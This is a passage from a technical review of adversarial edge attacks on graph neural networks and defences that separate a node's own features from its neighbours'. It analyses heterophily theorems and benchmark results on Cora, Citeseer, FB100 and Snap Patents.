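| 5 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 33 |

A reversal is easiest with two classes. The case d ≤ |Y| − 2 then never arises for a target with any neighbours, and d₁ is only 1 + 2/d. At h = 0, a gambit with two neighbours is enough for a reversal if the target has at least three.

In that graph, each class links only to the other, so a same-class edge misleads the network. With ten neighbours per node, adding one same-class edge lowers the margin from 1 to 0.90. In a graph where every edge joins nodes of the same class, adding a false edge to the other class also lowers the margin to 0.90. For two classes and reasonably high degrees, perfect heterophily is therefore about as robust as perfect homophily.

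The real graphs in the same paper are far from this case. In the Snap Patents sample, λ is about −0.08 and the average degree is about 5. A reversal at equal degrees needs 25 neighbours, and no gambit with 12 or fewer can cause one, whatever the target's degree. In FB100, λ is slightly positive, so Theorem 1 applies and the direction cannot reverse. These graphs provide little evidence about the reversal unless attackers pick well-connected gambits, which they did not do in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

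### Where averaging erases the classes

Zhu and colleagues exclude one value of h from the theorem:

$$h = \frac{d-|Y|+1}{d\,|Y|},$$

which is the same as dλ = −1. Here r, the fraction of the class signal left after one round of averaging, is zero. The node's own features and the evidence from its neighbours cancel exactly, and no weight matrix can recover the classes.

With five classes and d = 10, for example, the excluded value is h = 0.12. A node then has on average 1.2 neighbours of its own class and 8.8 of other classes, or 2.2 from each of the other four. The self-loop adds the node itself to its own class, raising that count to 2.2 as well. All five classes contribute equally to the average, so every node ends up with the same representation.

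Near this point the signal is tiny but not zero, and the trained weights must multiply it by 1/r² to restore a margin of 1. They multiply the effect of a false edge by the same factor. The table gives c for the same five classes and d = 10. An edge whose effect is larger than 1 flips the prediction.

| h | r² | c, gambit degree 3 | c, gambit degree 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0186 | +2.1 | −0.25 |
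| 0.05 | 0.0063 | +7.9 | −0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.0005 | +120 | +1.8 |
| 0.12 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| 0.15 | 0.0012 | +63 | +3.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.0083 | +10 | +0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.186 | +0.83 | +0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.597 | +0.38 | +0.07 |

The largest of these numbers are not believable. Zhu and colleagues define the loss on class probabilities, which limits it to values between −1 and 1, whereas the linear network's scores have no limit. At h = 0.10, the weights also have to multiply the signal by about 1,900, and they would multiply the noise in real features too. A real GCN near this point would probably be inaccurate even without an attack.

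The model gives every node near the target the same degree, so these nodes all reach the excluded point at the same λ. In a real graph with λ = −0.1875, only nodes with five or six neighbours would be close to it. The table also shows that the problem extends beyond heterophilous graphs. At the chance level, where neighbours carry no information, only the node's own share of the average is left, and one edge to a gambit with three neighbours still raises the loss by 10.

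*When Do Graph Neural Networks Help with Node Classification?* (Luan, Hua and colleagues, 2023) describes a related effect on accuracy, the mid-homophily pitfall, in which intermediate values of h can make classes harder to tell apart than very low values do. In the paper's two-class model, averaging over neighbours multiplies the distance between the class means by |2h − 1|, which equals |λ| and is zero at h = 0.5. This average leaves out the node itself. Including it, as a GCN does, moves the zero to h = 0.45 for nodes with ten neighbours. *What Is Missing In Homophily?* (2024) cites an earlier result in which the worst value is 1/(|Y| + 1), also a little below chance.

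Averaging causes the loss of signal, and other ways of using the same edges avoid it. Luan and colleagues also consider a filter that subtracts the neighbours' average from the node's own features. It multiplies the distance between the class means by 2(1 − h), so the full distance remains at h = 0.5.

### With the averages recomputed

Theorem 2 makes the same assumption as Theorem 1, that an added edge leaves the existing averaging weights unchanged. Dropping this assumption for Theorem 1 changed the sizes of the effects but rarely their direction. Dropping it makes more difference on heterophilous graphs.

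For the example with five classes, h = 0.05 and d = 10, the recomputed formulas from the previous section give the following margins, compared with 1 before the attack.

| Gambit's degree | Edge to another class | Edge within the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | above 1 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 5.89 |
| 20 | above 1 | 1.05 |
| 50 | above 1 | 0.23 |

Adding an edge to a gambit node in another class now lowers the margin only if that node had at most one neighbour, and adding an edge to one in the same class lowers it only if that node had at least 21. If the gambit node had 2 to 20 neighbours, no single added edge lowers the margin. With fixed weights, by contrast, adding an edge to the gambit node of degree 3 in another class raised the loss by 7.9.

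The difference arises because the gambit, once connected to the target, passes some of the target's own features back to it. This effect is minor in most graphs, but it matters here because only 0.6% of the target's class signal survives two rounds of averaging in the clean graph. A gambit with three neighbours returns more than twice as much, 1.7%.

The reversal still occurs after the correction. In the two-class graph with h = 0 and ten neighbours per node, an edge to a same-class node of equal degree lowers the margin to 0.85, and an edge to the other class raises it to 1.02. However, the exact thresholds no longer hold, at least for graphs near the excluded point. The degree of 12 in the earlier example is best read as a property of the proof's weighting.

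### When the other classes are not evenly mixed

Both theorems assume that a node's neighbours from other classes are spread evenly across those classes, which lets a single number, λ, describe the whole neighbourhood. The assumption always holds when there are two classes, but it is a strong one when there are more, and real heterophilous graphs often violate it.

Wang and colleagues drop it in their heterophilous stochastic block model, which generates random graphs. The model assigns each node a class at random, then draws each edge with a probability that depends on the classes of the two nodes it joins. Simpler block models use one probability for edges within a class and another for edges between classes, but this one has a separate probability for every pair of classes. Node features in each class are normally distributed around that class's mean.

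Under even mixing, the separability gain F from the previous section reduces to |λ|√D. In a graph with five classes, |λ| is at most 0.25 on the heterophilous side, so even at h = 0, averaging helps only if nodes have more than 16 neighbours.

Uneven mixing can give much better results at the same h. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues generated graphs with five classes and an average degree of 25. A fraction h of each node's neighbours came from its own class, twice that fraction from the next class along, and the rest evenly from the other three.

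| h | λ | F if mixing were even | F for the actual pattern | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 1.82 to 2.24 | 89.2% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 to 1.37 | 71.8% |
| 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.97 to 1.04 | 59.9% |

A neural network that ignored the edges reached 71.1% accuracy. At h = 0.20, homophily is exactly at chance level and evenly mixed neighbours would carry no information, yet the GCN did as well as that network. When the researchers kept the same pattern of neighbours and varied the average degree from 5 to 350, accuracy rose with degree, and the pattern went from hurting the GCN to helping it.

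Degree matters for a different reason here than in Theorem 2. In Wang and colleagues' model, averaging over more neighbours removes more of the noise in the features, so a small difference between two classes' neighbourhoods can help tell the classes apart. Zhu and colleagues' features have no noise, and degree matters only because it sets the weight of a node relative to its neighbours. The block-model experiments also involve no attacks, so they bear on Theorem 2's assumptions but don't test its predictions.

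Classes in real graphs often mix unevenly. In the full Snap Patents graph, 74% of the neighbours of nodes in the fourth class belong to the fifth class, 26% belong to the fourth, and almost none belong to the other three. Wang and colleagues count edges in one direction only, and the classes are based on patent dates, so the pattern probably reflects citations running from newer patents to older ones. Treating the edges as undirected, as Zhu and colleagues do, would make it less clear. In Actor, by contrast, all five classes have nearly the same neighbour distribution, and the GCN reached 30% accuracy, compared with 35% for a neural network that ignores edges.

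Such patterns may still contain little useful information, because most real heterophilous graphs have low label informativeness. Platonov and colleagues name one exception, roman-empire, a graph of words from a Wikipedia article. High informativeness combined with low homophily appeared mainly in synthetic graphs.

Wang and colleagues' evidence that high degree compensates for similar neighbourhoods in real graphs is also weak. On Squirrel, where the average degree is 76, the GCN reached 61% accuracy, compared with 37% without edges, but duplicate nodes inflate that gap. On Workers, a two-class graph with an average degree of 44, the GCN improved accuracy from 76.8% to 78.7%, but the larger class contains 78% of the nodes, so always guessing that class would do about as well. The theoretical threshold for a helpful pattern is roughly F = 1, yet the researchers chose separate thresholds for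 individual real graphs, from 0.12 for Squirrel to 0.9 for Snap Patents. They argue that correlations between features and edges justify the lower values, but choosing thresholds graph by graph makes the agreement with the theory less impressive.

The theorems' other assumption about neighbourhoods, that every node has the same fraction h of same-class neighbours, fails too. In Amazon-ratings, a network of products, nodes in the first class have on average 38% of their neighbours in that class, with a spread of 36 percentage points around that figure. In the block model, variation of this kind limits what degree can achieve. If δ is the size of the variation, γ the distance between two class means and σ the noise in the features, the average degree D acts like a degree of

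$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{D}+\dfrac{\gamma^2\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}},$$

which stops growing once D is large.

Uneven mixing can also overturn Theorem 2's conclusion about which edges do harm. Suppose five classes are arranged in a circle, each node has 20 neighbours drawn equally from the two adjacent classes, and the averaging weights stay fixed as in the proof. Since h = 0, the theorem's formula predicts a reversal, in which an edge to a same-class gambit node with 20 neighbours should raise the loss by 0.19 and edges to other classes should have no effect.

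When the calculation is repeated with the circular pattern, the gambit's message is now mostly a mixture of the two adjacent classes. The trained weights turn that mixture into almost equal support for the target's class and those two classes, so a same-class edge raises the loss by less than 0.001. An edge to an adjacent class also has practically no effect. An edge to either of the two classes on the far side of the circle raises the loss by 0.10, because it lowers the score of the true class and raises the scores of wrong ones. The harmful edges are therefore cross-class edges that break the pattern, and adding them leaves h at 0.

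## What attacks do to real graphs

The theorems cover a simplified network in which all nodes of a class have identical features. Real graphs are less uniform, but it is fairly easy to check whether attacks on them have the effect the theorems predict by running an attack, listing the edges it changed, and examining the labels and features of the nodes they connect. Researchers were doing this before the theorems existed.

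### Early measurements

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, studied feature similarity in a citation graph. (They call it Cora-ML, but its 2,708 nodes match the ordinary Cora.) They trained a two-layer GCN on the graph and examined the nodes it classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.8. Each node is a paper, and its features record which words from a fixed vocabulary the paper contains. The researchers compared papers by Jaccard similarity, the number of words both papers contain divided by the number at least one contains. Two papers with 20 words each, four of them shared, score 4/36, or 0.11.

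Wu and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that picks edges by the gradient of the model's loss. Afterwards, the target nodes had many more neighbours that had low similarity to them. They also describe a Nettack run against a node with three neighbours. Nettack removed the edge to a neighbour with a similarity of 0.113 and added edges to two nodes that had no words in common with the target. It could also change features, but it changed none.

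The paper presents the FGSM result as histograms, without percentages, and the histograms cover features but not labels. Two papers picked at random from the graph would probably also share few words, so an attack that ignored features would lower feature similarity too.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) also compared labels. They ran three untargeted poisoning attacks, Metattack, Topology attack and DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally"), on Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs (a network of political blogs with two classes and no node features). They trained on 10% of the nodes, used budgets of 5% to 25% of the edges, and repeated each experiment five times. Topology attack uses gradient descent to search for all the changes together. DICE uses the true labels to delete random edges within classes and add random edges between them.

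With a budget of 5%, Metattack mostly added edges between nodes with different labels and very dissimilar features, and mostly deleted edges between nodes with the same label and similar features. Jin and colleagues give these results only as charts, so the exact shares are unknown. DICE follows the same pattern for labels by design, so its results are not evidence of what makes an attack effective.

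They do give exact numbers of additions and deletions.

| Graph | Metattack, 5% budget | Metattack, 25% budget | Topology attack, 25% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 226 added, 27 deleted | 981 added, 287 deleted | 1,269 added, 0 deleted |
| Citeseer | 181 added, 2 deleted | 743 added, 174 deleted | 918 added, 0 deleted |
| Polblogs | 732 added, 103 deleted | 2,500 added, 1,678 deleted | 3,958 added, 163 deleted |

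Attacks mostly add edges, but that alone doesn't show that additions do more damage than deletions. Only about 0.16% of the node pairs in Cora have an edge, so an attacker who flipped pairs at random would almost always add one.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense From a Data Distribution Perspective*, addressed this problem by attacking a dense synthetic graph. Its 300 nodes are split into two equal classes, and every node is connected to all the others in its class and to none in the other class. The graph has about as many possible edge additions (22,500) as deletions (22,350), but additions still made up 72% of Metattack's changes at a 5% budget and 82% at a 20% budget. This agrees with the earlier calculation for plain averages, where additions did more damage than deletions.

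### One edge per target

Zhu and colleagues tested their theorems with Nettack, allowing one edge change per target. They drew three random sets of 60 targets from each of five graphs. They then kept only the targets that the surrogate GCN classified correctly on the clean graph, and only the effective attacks, meaning those that raised the loss, whether or not they caused a misclassification.

The table adds a baseline that the paper doesn't give, the share of random node pairs that would belong to different classes if the classes were balanced.

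| Graph | Effective attacks | Additions | Increased heterophily, true labels | Random pairs in different classes | Increased heterophily, predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 150 | 99.33% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Pubmed | 153 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 121 | 100% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| FB100 | 112 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Snap Patents (sample) | 51 | 100% | 64.71% | 80% | 100% |

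The results on the three homophilous graphs match what Theorem 1 predicts. Pubmed is the most convincing case because none of the 153 attacks joined nodes of the same class, whereas a third of random edge additions would have.

The other two graphs look quite different by true labels. Half of the edges that Nettack added to FB100 joined nodes of the same class, as expected from random additions. On Snap Patents, 18 of the 51 added edges (35%) joined nodes of the same class, compared with 13% of the edges already in the graph. Together, those additions would raise h slightly. The number of attacks is small and the classes may not be balanced, so the gap between 65% and 80% may not mean much. But these results show no sign that effective attacks generally lower homophily by true labels.

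Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the surrogate GCN's mistakes. If the GCN misclassifies a node of the target's own class as class B, an edge between that node and the target joins two nodes of the same true class but still pushes the target's prediction towards B. The class the GCN predicted for the gambit, the node Nettack connected to the target, always differed from the target's class, whether or not that prediction was correct.

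Such mistakes are rare on Cora, where the GCN classified about 83% of the targets correctly in the same paper's larger experiment. It classified 56% correctly on FB100, which has two classes, and 31% on Snap Patents, which has five. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that using true rather than predicted labels makes little difference to an attack on a homophilous graph. When they gave Metattack the true labels on Cora instead of the surrogate's predictions, the GCN's accuracy under attack fell only from 60.3% to 58.8%.

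The perfect score for predicted labels is less impressive than it looks, however. Nettack picks the edge that most favours a wrong class according to its surrogate, and the predicted labels also come from a GCN. A node that a GCN assigns to class B will usually send its neighbours evidence for class B. The most harmful edge should therefore lead to a node with a different predicted class, almost regardless of the graph's homophily. The main exception is the reversal in Theorem 2, where the gambit's averaged message counts against the class the network correctly assigns it.

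### The reversal remains untested

Zhu and colleagues also plotted the degrees of the targets and gambits. On FB100 and Snap Patents, almost all the gambits had one or two neighbours, and none had more than five. They take this as support for Theorem 2, which implies that attacks using low-degree gambits should increase heterophily. Their reading is fair, but these attacks could not have shown the reversal that the theorem implies for well-connected nodes. As the previous section explained, the reversal cannot happen on FB100, and on Snap Patents it requires a gambit with at least 13 neighbours.

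The absence of well-connected gambits is not evidence against the reversal either. Nettack returns only the most harmful change it finds for each target, so a same-class edge to a well-connected node could do real damage without ever appearing in the results. The GCN's weighting makes such edges unlikely choices. The weight of a new edge is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d+2)(d_a+2)}},$$

where d and d_a are the degrees of the target and the gambit before the change. For the same target, an edge to a gambit with one neighbour has 2.2 times the weight of an edge to a gambit with 13.

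Other attacks also tend to use low-degree gambits, even on homophilous graphs. *GUARD* (2022) ran three gradient-based attacks on Cora and PubMed and counted how often each node served as a gambit. More than half of the 500 nodes used most often had two neighbours or fewer. The top 50 nodes accounted for almost 90% of the selections on Cora and almost 80% on PubMed. If Nettack also reuses gambits this heavily, the 51 attacks on Snap Patents may involve far fewer than 51 different gambits.

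A direct test of the reversal would start with a graph whose h is well below chance. Instead of letting the attack choose the edges, the experimenter would add same-class edges between well-connected nodes and measure whether the loss rises.

### Where poisoning lowers homophily

When an attack poisons the whole graph, the fall in h is a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model loses. In Jin and colleagues' experiments on Cora, with a budget of 20%, DICE added 504 edges and deleted 509. Each of these changes lowers homophily by design, and together they reduced h from 0.80 to 0.70. Metattack added 788 edges and deleted 245, which could not have reduced h below 0.68. Yet the GCN's accuracy fell from 83% to 77% under DICE and to 49% under Metattack. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a node are neighbours of each other, fell further under DICE, from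 0.24 to 0.16, than under Metattack, where it fell to 0.20.

Zhan and Pei (2021), in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, found that Metattack concentrates its changes around the training nodes. With an overall budget of 20% on Cora, it made more changes between training nodes than there were original edges between them.

Li and colleagues counted Metattack's changes to Cora by location, with 10% of the nodes in the training set and a budget of 20%. The attack made 79 changes between two training nodes, 919 between a training node and a node outside the training set, and 15 between two nodes outside it. About 99% of the changes therefore involved a training node, compared with about 19% if the attack had spread them evenly over the graph.

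These counts suggest that homophily falls much more around training nodes than around other nodes. There are 4.3 changes per training node and 0.4 per other node, in a graph where the average node has 4.1 neighbours. If every change added an edge to a different class and the training nodes were typical before the attack, the average training node would go from 80% same-class neighbours to about 39%, while the average other node would fall to about 73%. Some of the changes are deletions, but allowing for them barely alters these figures.

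Zhan and Pei showed how much the location of the changes matters by training a GCN on the validation nodes of the same poisoned graph instead of the original training nodes. At a 20% budget, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 80.5%, although h was the same. They also modified DICE so that 10% of its changes fell inside the training set and the other 90% next to it. This made little difference at small budgets, but at a 50% budget the misclassification rate was 56% higher than with ordinary DICE.

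A false edge between a training node and a test node could do harm by passing features to either one. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by making these edges one-way. The attack did more damage than the original Metattack when only the training nodes received features through them, and much less when only the test nodes did.

In these poisoning attacks, the model learns its weights from training nodes with corrupted neighbourhoods and then applies them to test nodes whose neighbourhoods are mostly intact. *Dealing with the Unevenness* (Zhan and Pei, 2024) describes this as a shift in the distribution of the training set. Theorem 1 describes a different mechanism, in which the weights are fixed and a false edge gives the model wrong information about the target itself.

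Li and colleagues prove a related result for a homophilous graph with two classes in which every node has k neighbours. If an attacker spreads false edges, amounting to a fraction Δ of all edges, evenly among the training nodes, each gains Δk/t neighbours, where t is the fraction of nodes in the training set. With k = 4 and Δ = 5%, each training node gains two neighbours if t is 10%, but only 0.4 if t is 50%. The same number of false edges therefore moves the averaged features of a smaller training set further from those of the test nodes.

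Metattack mostly changes edges that involve a training node because it accounts for the model being retrained on the altered graph. When Li and colleagues froze the surrogate's weights after training on the clean Cora graph, 429 of the attack's 506 changes joined two nodes outside the training set, compared with 3 of 505 for the normal version. A GCN trained on the graph altered by the frozen version reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for the normal attack and 83.6% on the clean graph.

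An evasion attack takes place after the model has learned its weights, so changing edges around the training nodes does little to help the attacker. PR-BCD, an attack designed for evasion, made 665 of its 734 changes to Citeseer between two nodes outside the training set. The timing of an attack, before or after training, therefore affects where in the graph homophily falls.

It also depends on how researchers split the data. Li and colleagues divide each part of the graph's share of the changes by its share of the edges, so a value of 1 means the two shares are equal. The table compares Metattack with PGD, a version of Topology attack, on Cora at a 10% budget.

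| Attack | Training set's share of nodes | Between training nodes | Between training and other nodes | Between other nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 10% | 11.9 | 4.9 | 0.01 |
| Metattack | 50% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Metattack | 90% | 0.4 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| PGD | 10% | 22.2 | 4.3 | 0.00 |
| PGD | 50% | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| PGD | 90% | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.00 |

Metattack concentrates on either the training nodes or the remaining nodes, whichever group is smaller, whereas PGD concentrates on the training nodes even when they make up most of the graph. With 90% of the nodes in the training set, Metattack still cut accuracy from 94% to 79%, while PGD had almost no effect. Most experiments train on about 10% of the nodes, which partly explains why attacks concentrate around training nodes. Li and colleagues found similar patterns on Citeseer and Polblogs but did not test a clearly heterophilous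 graph.

They also built an attack from these observations. It adds random edges between classes without computing gradients, using only nodes of below-average degree and making sure that every edge has at least one end in the training set. On Citeseer it did about as much damage as Metattack, and more at small budgets. At a 20% budget it took a quarter of a second, compared with about nine minutes for Metattack. When poisoning a homophilous graph with a small training set, most of Metattack's damage seems to come from joining different classes, choosing low-degree nodes and staying close to the training set.

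## Keeping a node's own features separate from its neighbours'

In a GCN, a false edge dilutes a node's own features, which are the one input a structural attack cannot change. As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose a design that earlier researchers developed to improve accuracy on heterophilous graphs. The model processes the representation of a node's own features (the ego-embedding) separately from the representations of its neighbours, then combines them.

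### Six models with this design

In general form, layer k computes

$$r_v^{(k)} = \text{ENC}\Big(\text{AGGR}_1\big(r_v^{(k-1)},\dots,r_v^{(0)}\big),\ \text{AGGR}_2\big(\{r_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big),$$

where N(v) is the set of v's neighbours. AGGR₁ handles the node itself, AGGR₂ handles its neighbours, and ENC combines the results. AGGR₁ can also reach back to earlier layers, which is called a skip connection. Skip connections matter because a node's representation already contains its neighbours' features after one layer. Only the initial representation, r⁽⁰⁾, is independent of the edges.

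GraphSAGE is the simplest case. It places the two parts side by side and lets training choose separate weights for each:

$$r_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(\text{CONCAT}\big(r_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{MEAN}\{r_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\,W\Big).$$

It has no skip connection, so the "own" part in its second layer already includes information from the neighbours, mixed in by the first. H2GCN avoids this by concatenating the outputs of all its layers, including r⁽⁰⁾, into the final representation. It also keeps two-step neighbours separate from direct neighbours.

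APPNP first predicts each node's class from its own features with an ordinary neural network. It then repeatedly blends those predictions across edges:

$$R^{(k)} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{A}_{\text{sym}}R^{(k-1)} + \alpha R^{(0)}.$$

Here Ã_sym is the normalised adjacency matrix, and the user chooses α, the weight of the node's own prediction. GPR-GNN replaces α with weights that it learns, one for each distance in the graph:

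$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\tilde{A}_{\text{sym}}^{\,k}R^{(0)}.$$

The k = 0 term is the ego-embedding. FAGCN adds a fixed multiple of r⁽⁰⁾ to a weighted sum over neighbours, where the weights can be negative. CPGNN multiplies the neighbours' class predictions by a learned matrix that describes which classes tend to link, then adds the result to the node's own initial prediction.

These models separate a node's own information from its neighbours' to different degrees. In APPNP and GPR-GNN, for example, the adjacency matrix usually includes self-loops, so the neighbour term also contains some of the node's own prediction. In all six models, a node's own features can keep their weight when its edges change.

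The design takes little compute. In Zhu and colleagues' timings on Cora, 200 training iterations took 17 seconds for GraphSAGE and 11 seconds for the GCN. GCN-SVD, a defence that trains a GCN on a simplified version of the adjacency matrix, took 135 seconds.

### How much a heavier ego weight helps

Theorem 3 compares two layers in the simplified setting of Theorem 1. One is the plain average with a self-loop. The other gives the node's own features a chosen weight α and its neighbours' average the rest:

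$$f(A,X;\alpha) = \big((1-\alpha)\bar{A} + \alpha I\big)XW.$$

Ā averages over the neighbours only, and I is the identity matrix. The theorem is about a two-layer network, but the proof covers a single layer.

The derivation is short. The node's own features carry the full class signal and the neighbours' average carries a fraction λ, so the layer leaves a fraction

$$s = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\lambda.$$

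As before, W undoes this shrinkage, and every node starts with a margin of 1. Now an attacker adds an edge from the target to a gambit node of another class. As in Theorem 1, the proof holds the existing averaging weights fixed and gives the new edge a weight based on the gambit's degree, here (1 − α)/d_a. The gambit's class gains that much signal, W magnifies it by 1/s, and the attack loss rises by

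$$\frac{1-\alpha}{d_a\,[\alpha + (1-\alpha)\lambda]}.$$

If λ is positive, a larger α shrinks the numerator and enlarges the denominator, and both changes reduce the damage. The plain average corresponds to α = 1/(d + 1), where d is the target's degree. The theorem has 1/(d_a + 1) instead, and its proof uses both expressions. They are equal when the target and the gambit have the same number of neighbours.

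If u = α/s is the share of a node's clean signal that comes from its own features, the loss rises by (1 − u)/(λd_a). For two layers with the same fixed weights, it rises by (1 − u²)/(λd_a), so the theorem's conclusion still holds, but the protection is weaker. The table is for seven classes, h = 0.8, and four neighbours each for target and gambit.

| Ego weight α | One layer, weights fixed | One layer, averages recomputed | Two layers, weights fixed |
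|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The third column corrects the fixed-weights assumption, and a large α still helps. It also shows an advantage that the proof does not cover, which is that a separate ego weight stays the same however many edges the attacker adds. With four neighbours, a plain average gives the node's own features the same weight as α = 0.2, but adding an edge lowers that weight to 0.17. The loss then rises by 0.37, compared with 0.35 for α = 0.2.

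With a single layer, any α above 0.5 makes the prediction immune to structural attacks in this setting, because the neighbours together cannot outweigh the node itself. With two layers, the threshold is about 0.71.

This immunity requires every node's own features to point to the right class. In the five-paper example from the first section, if an attacker adds false citations from paper 2, whose own A-share is 0.8, to papers 4 and 5, the plain average falls to 0.48 and the model assigns paper 2 to class B. A layer with α = 0.5 gets 0.60 and keeps it in class A. But paper 3 has an A-share of only 0.4 and depends on its neighbours for a correct classification. With α = 0.8 its average is 0.45, so the model misclassifies it even without an attack.

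### Below the chance level

When λ is negative, a node's own features and its neighbours' average partly cancel in the layer of Theorem 3, as they do in a plain average. They cancel completely at α = |λ|/(1 + |λ|). For five classes and h = 0.05, where λ = −0.1875, this happens at α = 0.16.

Suppose the target and the gambit each have ten neighbours in that graph. The plain average then has an ego weight of α = 0.09, so the neighbours dominate, and adding an edge to a node of the *same* class raises the loss by 1.14. At α = 0.2 the node's own features dominate, and the harmful edge is now one to a node of another class, which raises the loss by 1.6. The rise is only 0.12 at α = 0.5 and 0.03 at α = 0.8. A small increase in the ego weight can therefore make the attack more damaging, while a large one still protects well.

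For gambits with more than 1/|λ| neighbours, the inequalities in Zhu and colleagues' proof lead to different advice, which is to make α smaller than it is in the plain average. Zhu and colleagues compare the two layers only on edges that harm both, so their proof doesn't cover values of α beyond the point of cancellation, where a different kind of edge is harmful.

The cancellation itself arises because this layer applies one weight matrix to the blend. GraphSAGE and H2GCN have separate weights for the two parts and can give the neighbours' part a negative weight, so that the two kinds of evidence add up. In the simplified setting, any weights w₀ for the node and w₁ for its neighbours with w₀ + w₁λ = 1 fit the clean data perfectly. The smallest such pair, which the usual penalty on large weights favours, is

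$$w_0 = \frac{1}{1+\lambda^2},\qquad w_1 = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda^2}.$$

With the other averaging weights fixed, a harmful edge then raises the loss by |w₁|/d, which is 0.02 in the heterophilous example from the table and 0.12 in the homophilous one. The increase is zero at the chance level, because the model learns to ignore uninformative neighbours. This is a stronger argument for separate aggregators than Theorem 3, at least for graphs near or below chance. But real features are noisy, so a trained model will rely on the neighbours more than this calculation suggests.

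### Targeted attacks in the 2022 benchmark

Zhu and colleagues tested the six models alongside ordinary GNNs and existing defences. Each had two layers with 64 hidden units. They used 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. In each graph, they used Nettack to attack three random sets of 60 targets, with a budget equal to each target's degree. Unlike the original Nettack study, they did not restrict the targets to nodes that a GCN classifies correctly, because they thought the restriction would favour the GCN.

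The table shows the percentage of targets classified correctly after poisoning, and includes clean accuracy only for Cora. GAT is a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. GNNGuard reduces the influence of edges between dissimilar nodes, and the models ending in "SVD" use the simplified adjacency matrix.

| Model | Cora, clean | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | FB100 | Snap Patents |
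|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| GAT | 84.4 | 13.9 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPR-GNN | 82.2 | 21.7 | 24.4 | 13.9 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| FAGCN | 83.3 | 26.1 | 25.6 | 27.8 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2 | 36.7 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 33.9 | 16.7 |
| H2GCN | 82.8 | 38.9 | 27.2 | 44.4 | 27.8 | 12.8 |
| CPGNN | 81.7 | 47.2 | 40.6 | 60.0 | 49.4 | 21.7 |
| APPNP | 72.2 | 58.3 | 56.1 | 79.4 | 36.7 | 25.0 |
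| GNNGuard | 77.2 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 73.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| GCN-SVD | 75.6 | 53.3 | 28.9 | out of memory | 41.7 | 25.0 |
| H2GCN-SVD | 74.4 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 86.1 | 59.4 | 28.9 |
| GraphSAGE-SVD | 77.2 | 71.7 | 67.8 | 81.1 | 60.0 | 26.7 |
| Network without edges | 64.4 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 86.1 | 57.8 | 30.0 |

GraphSAGE is the cleanest test of the design because, as Zhu and colleagues note, it is very similar to a GCN with separate aggregators added. On Cora, it was twice as accurate as the GCN under attack and almost equally accurate on clean data. Its advantage under attack ranged from 11 points on Citeseer to 34 on FB100. However, the attacks still made it misclassify more than half of the Cora targets it had previously classified correctly.

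The other models vary widely. On Cora, GPR-GNN's advantage over the GCN is six targets out of 180, which could easily be chance. APPNP did far better, but Zhu and colleagues ran it with α = 0.9, which by its formula means that nine tenths of the final prediction comes from the node's own features. Its clean accuracy was ten points below the GCN's. GPR-GNN also used α = 0.9, but only to set the initial values of its learned weights.

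The bottom row most weakens the case for the design. It shows a network that ignores the edges, which beat all six models on all five graphs when they had no explicit defence. Even with a defence, the models clearly beat it only on Cora, by 13 targets. They led by four targets on FB100 and had no lead on the other three graphs. On Citeseer and Snap Patents, the edges were of little use even without an attack, because the GCN's clean accuracy on the targets was within about two points of the accuracy of the network without edges. For these graphs, a user worried about this attack would do better to discard the edges.

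Poisoning generally reduced accuracy more than evasion did. Under evasion, accuracy on Cora was 24% for the GCN, 44% for GraphSAGE and 68% for APPNP. CPGNN on FB100 was an exception, with accuracy falling to 16% under evasion compared with 49% under poisoning. Its protection under poisoning therefore seems to have depended on retraining with the false edges in place.

The published description of GCN-SVD does not specify whether to add self-loops before or after simplifying the adjacency matrix, so comparing the two versions tests the effect of giving a node's own features more weight. Adding self-loops afterwards makes them much heavier. With the strongest simplification on Citeseer, a self-loop had on average 22 times the weight of another entry when added afterwards and 9 times when added first. The version with heavier self-loops classified 60% of the poisoned targets correctly, compared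 with 33% for the other.

Zhu and colleagues used the lighter version to keep the design out of their baseline. This is a reasonable way to isolate the design's effect, but it exaggerates the practical gain over the existing defence. GraphSAGE-SVD's 71.7% on Cora is 18 points above the GCN-SVD result in the table, but only 4 above the heavier version at its best setting. On FB100, the heavier version had no consistent advantage over the lighter one and did worse at two of the four settings.

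### Untargeted attacks

For untargeted attacks, the researchers ran Metattack with a budget of 20% of each graph's edges and measured accuracy over the whole test set.

| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, poisoned | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.1 | 32.0 | 75.3 | 49.4 |
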